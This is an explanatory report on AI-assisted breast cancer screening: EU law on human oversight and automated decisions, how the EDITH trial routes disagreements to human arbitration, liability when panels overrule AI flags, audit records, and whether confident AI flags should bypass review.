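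The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It would therefore allow one radiologist to dismiss an AI flag, although a national programme can require two.

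These duties did not yet apply to AI medical devices in early December 2026. The Act's 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The Act doesn't govern screening in England, which is outside the EU.

The European Commission's breast screening guidelines, which are not legally binding, suggest using AI to support double reading and advise against replacing double reading with one reader supported by AI. A programme that follows them keeps two human readers, so using AI as the second reader, as in the London study, does not fit the advice. The two recommendations cover how many people read a mammogram, but not whose decision should stand when a person and the software disagree.

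### Whether AI could lawfully recall women by itself

The Swiss researchers state that recalling women based on AI flags, without a radiologist's involvement, "would not be ethically and legally permissible". They cite a 2021 review of AI in breast imaging and the European Society of Radiology's advice on the EU's AI Act. Neither source is a law, and Switzerland is not in the EU.

The AI Act doesn't clearly support such a broad claim. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system and override its output, which is different from requiring a radiologist to approve every recall beforehand. A programme in which staff monitored automatic recalls and could cancel them might comply.

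Data protection law is a bigger obstacle. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recall might count, since it can lead to more X-rays, a biopsy and days of worry, although a woman can decline it. The article allows exceptions, but when a decision uses health data, they require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

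Having a radiologist sign the decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a panel that approved every AI flag without properly reviewing it might not count as human involvement. The panels in Stockholm and London were clearly making their own decisions, since they dismissed most of the flags that came only from AI.

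EU radiation protection law also makes a qualified practitioner clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. This makes it hard to remove people from the process entirely.

The objection that best fits the Swiss simulation is that using its software, ProFound AI, to recall women without a human reader would go beyond the product's intended purpose. The manufacturer intended it for human readers to use as they interpret the images. This argument doesn't rule out AI recall in general, because a manufacturer could seek approval for a product intended to work alone.

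The ethical objection also depends on the design. In the simulation, AI flagged at least four times as many women as the real programme recalled. It would be hard to justify so many needless recalls when a panel could prevent most of them. A system that recalled only a few women, most of whom had cancer, would be much easier to defend. The claim is therefore right about the simulated workflow, but too broad if applied to every possible use.

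### How the EDITH trial settles disagreements

EDITH, the largest trial of AI in breast screening so far, leaves the final decision to people. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to about 30 sites. Its planned size is nearly 700,000 women over three years according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and 660,000 according to the trial's registration. The NHS will change its screening process only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to 张's Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

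According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three groups, so all women screened at a site that day follow the same procedure. It also randomly assigns each site one approved AI product.

| Group | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
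| Control | Two people | Cases under standard practice |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI | Disagreements between the person and AI |
| AI as triage | AI first, then one person if the likelihood of cancer is low or two if it is high | Disagreements, and every case with a very high AI score |

At arbitration, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision. This detail appears in the registration's description of the triage group, but the summary lists standard human arbitration for all three groups, so none uses AI as the arbitrator. An AI flag therefore has the same formal power as a human reader's, which is to send a case to arbitration but not to decide it.

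The registration and the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) both state that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can't apply to every woman, because no second person looks at a mammogram that one reader and AI both pass. The statement makes more sense for recalls. If the reader and AI both mark a mammogram for recall, a second person would have to confirm it, even at a site that normally arbitrates only disagreements.

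Two people can also take part in a decision without agreeing on it. When the reader's recommendation differs from AI's, a lone arbitrator could follow AI's and overrule the reader, either by dismissing a case the reader would recall or by recalling one the reader would not. The registration doesn't specify a voting rule for a divided panel, so sites may settle such cases differently.

Each site that joins starts with a short set-up phase in which two people read each mammogram as usual and may also consider the AI result. This lets staff get used to the AI output before it replaces a reader. The Warwick information sheet also tells women that they can opt out, in which case two people read their images without AI.

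EDITH limits extra recalls much more strictly than the London reader study did. An AI group passes the recall test if it has no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women, whereas London's five-point margin on specificity allowed about 49 extra false alarms per 1,000. The researchers count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain. With about 220,000 women in each group, these rates equal 440 extra recalls and 220 extra cancers found.

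The first results will leave out most of the cancers that panels miss by overruling AI, because the main analysis comes before data on interval cancers are complete. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028 and the final analysis needs at least three years of follow-up, so it will come in late 2031 at the earliest. The registered outcomes include the arbitration rate and reader behaviour at different AI thresholds, but not how many AI flags panels overrule or how many of the women in those cases later have cancer. The researchers could calculate both if the sites record each decision in enough detail.

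When recruitment started, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*). When the government announced the funding, the College's president, Katharine Halliday, said that AI carries major risks and that "expert clinical oversight will be essential" (*RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*).

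The staffing warning is well founded, because that oversight takes time from people who are already scarce. According to Warren and colleagues, Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with AI at five services would raise arbitrations by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, even though total reader time would fall. Services that don't let radiographers arbitrate would have to find radiologists for the extra cases or change who may decide them.

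### Who is liable when a panel overrules AI

If a panel dismisses an AI flag and the woman later has cancer, the software may have a dated record showing that it marked the right place, which a lawyer could present as a warning the panel ignored. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, says human oversight is essential for managing legal liability and keeping patients safe. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 43.7% of respondents named legal issues as a barrier to using AI. These sources are good evidence that the profession is concerned, but they don't show how a court would rule.

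In an American experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if AI had found the abnormality than if AI had also missed it. They tended to side with the patient less often when told how often the AI was wrong. The participants read short case descriptions rather than sitting through a trial, and none of the cases involved a screening panel.

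Error rates would matter a great deal in a real case about screening. About 96% of the women whose AI flags the London pairs overruled had no cancer diagnosis during follow-up. Someone who sees only the one flag that proved correct could easily conclude that the panel was careless. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of practitioners would have supported the decision and whether their reasons were logical. A panel that had recorded "unchanged since the last mammogram" could defend its decision much better than one that had recorded only "no recall".

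Liability also depends on the country's system. Norway and Sweden can compensate patients for avoidable injuries without proof that a particular clinician was negligent, so an overruled flag may put less personal pressure on radiologists there. For manufacturers, a new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, but only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would probably help a woman more if defective software had failed to flag her cancer than if a panel had dismissed a correct flag.

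### What a service should record

To learn whether its panels overrule AI too often, a service has to link each AI flag they dismiss to what happened to the woman afterwards. It needs the same information about dismissed flags from human readers for comparison.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who or what flagged the examination, and whether the reader had already seen the AI output | Separates independent flags from those that AI prompted |
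| AI score, threshold, software version and X-ray machine | The same score can mean different things on another machine or after an update |
| Position of each AI mark and each reader's finding | Shows whether a later cancer was at the spot the panel dismissed |
| What the panel saw, including AI output and earlier mammograms | Panels with different information may decide differently |
| Who decided, what they decided and why | Allows the service to check which reasons for dismissal are reliable |
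| Any later cancer, with its date, position, type and size | Shows whether the dismissal may have delayed a diagnosis |

The service should record the panel's reason at the meeting, before anyone knows the outcome. A short list would cover most cases, such as "no change from earlier images", "harmless calcification" and "nothing visible at the mark", with space for a comment. The service could then compare how many women in each group later had cancer. If cancers were unusually common after "no change", for example, the panel might need to be more careful with slow-growing findings.

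The position of the AI's mark is particularly important because an audit without it would count every overruled flag followed by cancer as a correct warning that the panel ignored, including the many London cases in which AI had marked the wrong place.

Services must also keep records long enough to compare overruled AI flags with cancers found later. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but British women wait three years between screens. In London, more than half of the cancers that followed an overruled AI flag were found only at the next round. A service that deleted its logs after six months would lose most of the information before it could use it. In EDITH, the company that hosts the AI reading deletes the patient information it holds within 30 days, while the universities keep the study data for 20 years after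 the trial ends. A service with a similar arrangement would need to copy the AI output into its own records straight away.

### Sending very confident AI flags straight to recall

The best argument for letting very confident AI flags skip arbitration is that panels dismiss some correct flags, which direct recall would prevent. Very high scores can also predict cancer well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least 28% of the women with scores in roughly the top 1% had cancer, so recalling all of them would have given about the same PPV as the AI group's recalls overall.

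But the radiologists had already found those cancers by recalling fewer than half of these women, and recalling the rest would probably have found few more. The 28% therefore greatly overstates what the extra recalls would achieve.

A lower cut-off makes this worse. In the Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, nearly 90% of the examinations in the top 5% of AI scores did not involve cancer. Recalling that entire 5% would by itself mean 50 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with about 33 per 1,000 in the whole Norwegian programme between 2017 and 2021.

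The type of finding might be a better guide to recall than the score alone. In the same study, 35 of 120 cancers with high scores were spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from the edge, but none of the 120 false alarms were. A rule that sent only confident flags on such masses straight to recall might cause few false alarms. However, radiologists had classified the findings knowing which women had cancer, and software would have to recognise the masses reliably on its own. Radiologists also tend to notice these masses, so the rule might not find many extra cancers.

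Direct recall is unlikely to save radiologists' time either. Based on the Norwegian timings given earlier, a discussion takes two radiologists about two minutes each, while a recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Skipping the panel would therefore save time only if the panel would have dismissed fewer than about one in 15 cases. In Stockholm, the panel dismissed 17% of examinations that both radiologists and AI had flagged, or about one in six.

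In EDITH and AIMS Norway, a very high AI score guarantees that a panel will discuss the case, but not that the woman will be recalled. The panel can reject an obvious false alarm, and the discussion protects the woman if her readers missed a cancer, unless the panel also fails to recognise it.

A service could use its audit records to check whether direct recall would do better. It would choose a score, find the women above it whom the panel had decided not to recall, and count how many later had cancer at the spot the AI had marked. In London, 3.9% of the women with overruled AI flags had cancer, compared with 20% of the women recalled in the AI arm. To match that 20%, cancer would have to be about five times as common among the unrecalled women above the chosen score as it was among all the women with overruled flags.
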